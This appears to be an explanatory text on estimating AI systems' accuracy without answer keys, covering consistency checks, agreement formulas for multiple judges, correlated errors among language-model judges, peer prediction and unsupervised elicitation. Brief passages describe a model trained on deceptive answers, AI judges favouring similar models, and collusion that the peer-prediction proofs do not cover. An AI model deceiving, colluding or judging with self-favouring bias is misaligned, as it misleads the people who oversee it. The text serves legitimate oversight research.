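Some methods try to estimate the accuracy of AI systems' answers without using any correct answers, whereas even a judge who can check only two facts about a fictional continent has access to some. Researchers using these methods look for contradictions within one system's answers or measure how much several systems' answers agree.

### What a contradiction proves

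Suppose a forecaster gives a new drug a 50% chance of passing its trial, and an 80% chance of being approved if it passes. The chance that it passes and is approved must then be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If the forecaster separately puts that chance at 48%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the drug can see this, but can't tell which number is wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test for systems that outperform people. The tester looks for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the system's answers fit that relation. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

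Contradictions put an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a judge marks 100 statements as true or false and later marks their 100 opposites. If she contradicts herself on 20 pairs, exactly one answer in each is wrong, so her accuracy is at most 90%. But it could be as low as 10%, if she got both answers wrong in the other 80 pairs. If she never contradicts herself, her accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

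Answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, someone who has read only the line about the battery in the invented story will wrongly say both that the captain has nothing to hide and that she would switch the beacon on if she had more power.

### Chess engines and forecasters

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. People can't tell whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right, but even a beginner can see that some positions must have equal evaluations. For instance, if there are no pawns and no castling, rotating the board shouldn't change the evaluation. A player with only one legal move is no better or worse off after making it.

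Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often the evaluation changed substantially when it should have stayed almost the same:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation moved by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% |
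| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% |

These failures are rare but can be severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. A program that deliberately searched for large contradictions found up to nine times as many, so the low failure rate on random positions may partly reflect a less thorough search.

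GPT-4 was inconsistent much more often when forecasting. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Telling it to consider both versions of the question before answering cut this to 2.9%, but didn't make its answers more consistent across rewordings of a question. A developer who trains a model to pass one consistency check therefore can't assume that it will pass others.

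Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They tested forecasters built on eight models against ten rules of probability, and measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a bettor can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

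They then compared these results with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the drug example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
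| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, the general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than scores on an exam unrelated to forecasting did. Much of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. The conditional check looks more useful, but the researchers needed the actual outcomes to learn that it worked better than the others.

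Consistency also looks like a poor target for training. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other, and this didn't reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question, which gives no information about what will happen.

### Working out accuracy from three judges

If several judges answer the same questions, a researcher can sometimes calculate each judge's accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose that every question has two options, that each judge is equally accurate whichever option is correct, and that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

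c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This becomes simpler with d = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Replacing each a with (1 + d) ÷ 2 gives

2c − 1 = d₁d₂

One agreement rate isn't enough to separate the two judges. They would agree 74% of the time if their accuracies were 90% and 80%, but also if both were about 85%. A third judge provides two more agreement rates, making three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives

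d₁² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2c₂₃ − 1)

Suppose a researcher has no answer key but knows that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for judge 2 and 0.4 for judge 3, which means accuracies of 80% and 70%.

Now suppose judges 1 and 2 start making some of the same mistakes, while each remains as accurate as before. They are both wrong on 7% of questions, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent, so they agree 84% of the time. Judge 3's agreement with each of them hasn't changed.

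| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if judges 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 70% | 67% |

Nobody has improved, but judge 1 now looks almost perfect. Judge 3, the only one whose mistakes are still independent, looks worse.

A fourth judge can reveal this problem. If her errors are independent of everyone else's, the researcher estimates judge 1's accuracy at 98% from any trio that includes judge 2, but at 90% from judges 1, 3 and 4. The mismatch shows that some errors are related.

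More judges don't help if they all share the same misreadings. Suppose that on 10% of questions, each judge chooses the same wrong answer as often as they choose the right answer on the other 90%. The agreement rates are still 74%, 66% and 62%, and the formula still gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but the true accuracies are 82%, 74% and 66%. Adding a fourth judge who falls for the same wrong answers wouldn't reveal the error, because the new agreement rates would also fit the formula. The formula measures how often each judge gives the answer that the judges tend to share, which may be wrong.

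Judges can also violate the independence assumption without influencing one another, because some questions are harder than others. If three judges each answer every question correctly in the easy half of a set and 60% in the hard half, their true accuracy is 80%. The formula gives 86%, even if their errors within the hard half are independent.

The same agreement rates would arise if the judges were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the researcher must assume that they are usually right. This assumption is risky for questions chosen because they mislead people. If three judges are each right on 40% of trick questions, each pair agrees 52% of the time, and the formula gives each judge an accuracy of 60%.

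Even when every assumption holds, the method needs many questions. With 400 questions, the estimate of judge 1's accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points when there is an answer key.

### Dawid and Skene, and imperfect medical tests

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces methods for combining several people's labels back to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who showed in 1979 how to estimate people's reliability from their disagreements. Their method is a more general version of this calculation. It gives each judge a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, instead of assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both, and it also estimates how common each answer is.

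The researcher usually starts by treating the majority's answers as provisionally correct. She works out each judge's error rates against those answers, uses the rates to weight each vote, and revises the answers. She repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method still assumes that errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, and it can't distinguish accurate judges from judges who are wrong as often as the accurate ones are right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to AI judges and uses the majority vote to decide which of the two estimated labels means "correct".

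Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate tests for a disease that no existing test detects perfectly. They can use latent-class analysis, in which they give several imperfect tests to the same patients, treat the disease as a hidden category, and estimate how often each test misses it or gives a false alarm. The estimates will be off if, say, two of the tests detect the same antibody. Both will miss patients who haven't produced it yet, and because the tests agree about those patients, both will seem more accurate than they are.

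A medical researcher can reduce this risk by combining tests that work in different ways, such as a blood test and a scan. It is much less clear that anyone can do the same with AI models.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

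A third is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one distractor attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will match about 54% of the time. Tempting distractors also make judges fail on the same questions, so the higher baseline doesn't make the three-judge formula valid. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

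Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

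Majority voting is less accurate when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, whereas the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

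*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors reduce a panel's accuracy. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 questions, for each of which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 human votes. The panel's majority was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual accuracies. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap, even with access to the correct answers.

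Kohli expresses this as the number of independent judges whose votes would carry the same amount of information:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges.

The newest figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with recorded preferences. These results are for the same 400 pairs of responses:

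| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 of 10 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 93% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 | 92% |

The three leading models, each from a different company, had the most strongly related errors. Adding weak models made the panel's errors more independent, but that panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models. A researcher who wants the best answers may therefore need different judges from one who wants to estimate accuracy from agreement.

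Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from errors in the recorded preferences, because when a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three models with a measured accuracy of 92% otherwise made independent mistakes, the mislabelled pairs alone would give a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their result, but they tested this with the ten weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that label errors matter less.

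The evidence against assuming independence is still strong, since it covers hundreds of models and several kinds of question.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

QuALITY's bonuses could pay a reader for joining a mistaken majority. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to avoid this weakness. It rewards people when their answers help predict other people's answers, rather than simply for agreeing.

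Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted such a rule for language models. An "expert" model predicts what a second model will answer. It then sees a first model's answer and predicts again. The first model earns

score = log(probability after seeing its answer) − log(probability before)

where both probabilities are those the expert gave to the second model's actual answer.

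In the invented question about the fugitive passenger, suppose the expert estimates a 40% chance that the second model will choose B. After seeing that the first model chose B, the expert raises this to 80%. If the second model does choose B, the first scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.69. But if every model chose A on every question, the expert would already predict A with certainty, and the first model's answer would score zero.

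Qiu and colleagues expect truthful answers to score well because a model that understands a question can often guess where others will go wrong, while a confused model is little help in predicting a better-informed one. They prove that if all the models share background beliefs, no model gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour scores higher.

To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

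The result is impressive for such a weak expert, but three of the four models whose answers it compared were not instructed to deceive, so honest answers already had a majority. The proofs also cover only a model that lies without colluding with others.

A more basic limit is that the peer prediction rule rewards models for reporting what they believe, even if they all believe the same falsehood. An honest report of that falsehood earns a high score because it predicts the others' answers very well. The rule can therefore discourage lying without correcting a shared mistake. The team calculated scores without using the answer keys for its 37,079 questions, but needed the keys to find out whether accuracy had recovered.

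### Searching for labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out a model's existing knowledge without labelled examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a large set of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and search for the set of true and false labels that is most coherent according to the model.

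The program scores a set of labels mainly by mutual predictability. For each claim, it hides the label, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up the logs of these probabilities. Labelling every claim "true" could also score well, so the program penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same problem true.

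The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck on an early mistake.

The researchers trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or an answer key:

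| Task | Trained on the search's labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |

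The blog task is especially relevant to oversight because people were right only 60% of the time. The model did much better than that without human labels, and the researchers could confirm this because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Wen, Ankner and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from a copy of the data and ran the search again.

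The method can only bring out ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers decided to prefer every poem that mentioned the sun, the search did no better than guessing, since nothing in the poems suggested that rule.

Truth may not be the most prominent idea either, because labels that record what most people believe, or what one character in a story would say, can be just as coherent as labels that record what is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding notes to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. They also tried training sets in which almost every example was correct, and mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer.

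None of the methods they tested worked reliably on any of these challenges. Combining methods, or adding labelled examples from easier tasks, only partly helped. They didn't run the 2025 search, but they did test a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence can improve accuracy. Many sets of answers may fit the evidence, and favouring those to which a pretrained model assigns high probability helps to rule out strange ones. This should work best where the model's training text is a good guide to the truth, which it may not be on a superhuman task.

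Some of these methods can also sort claims into two groups without showing which group is true. Canavan and colleagues labeled the groups true and false in whichever way best matched the correct answers.
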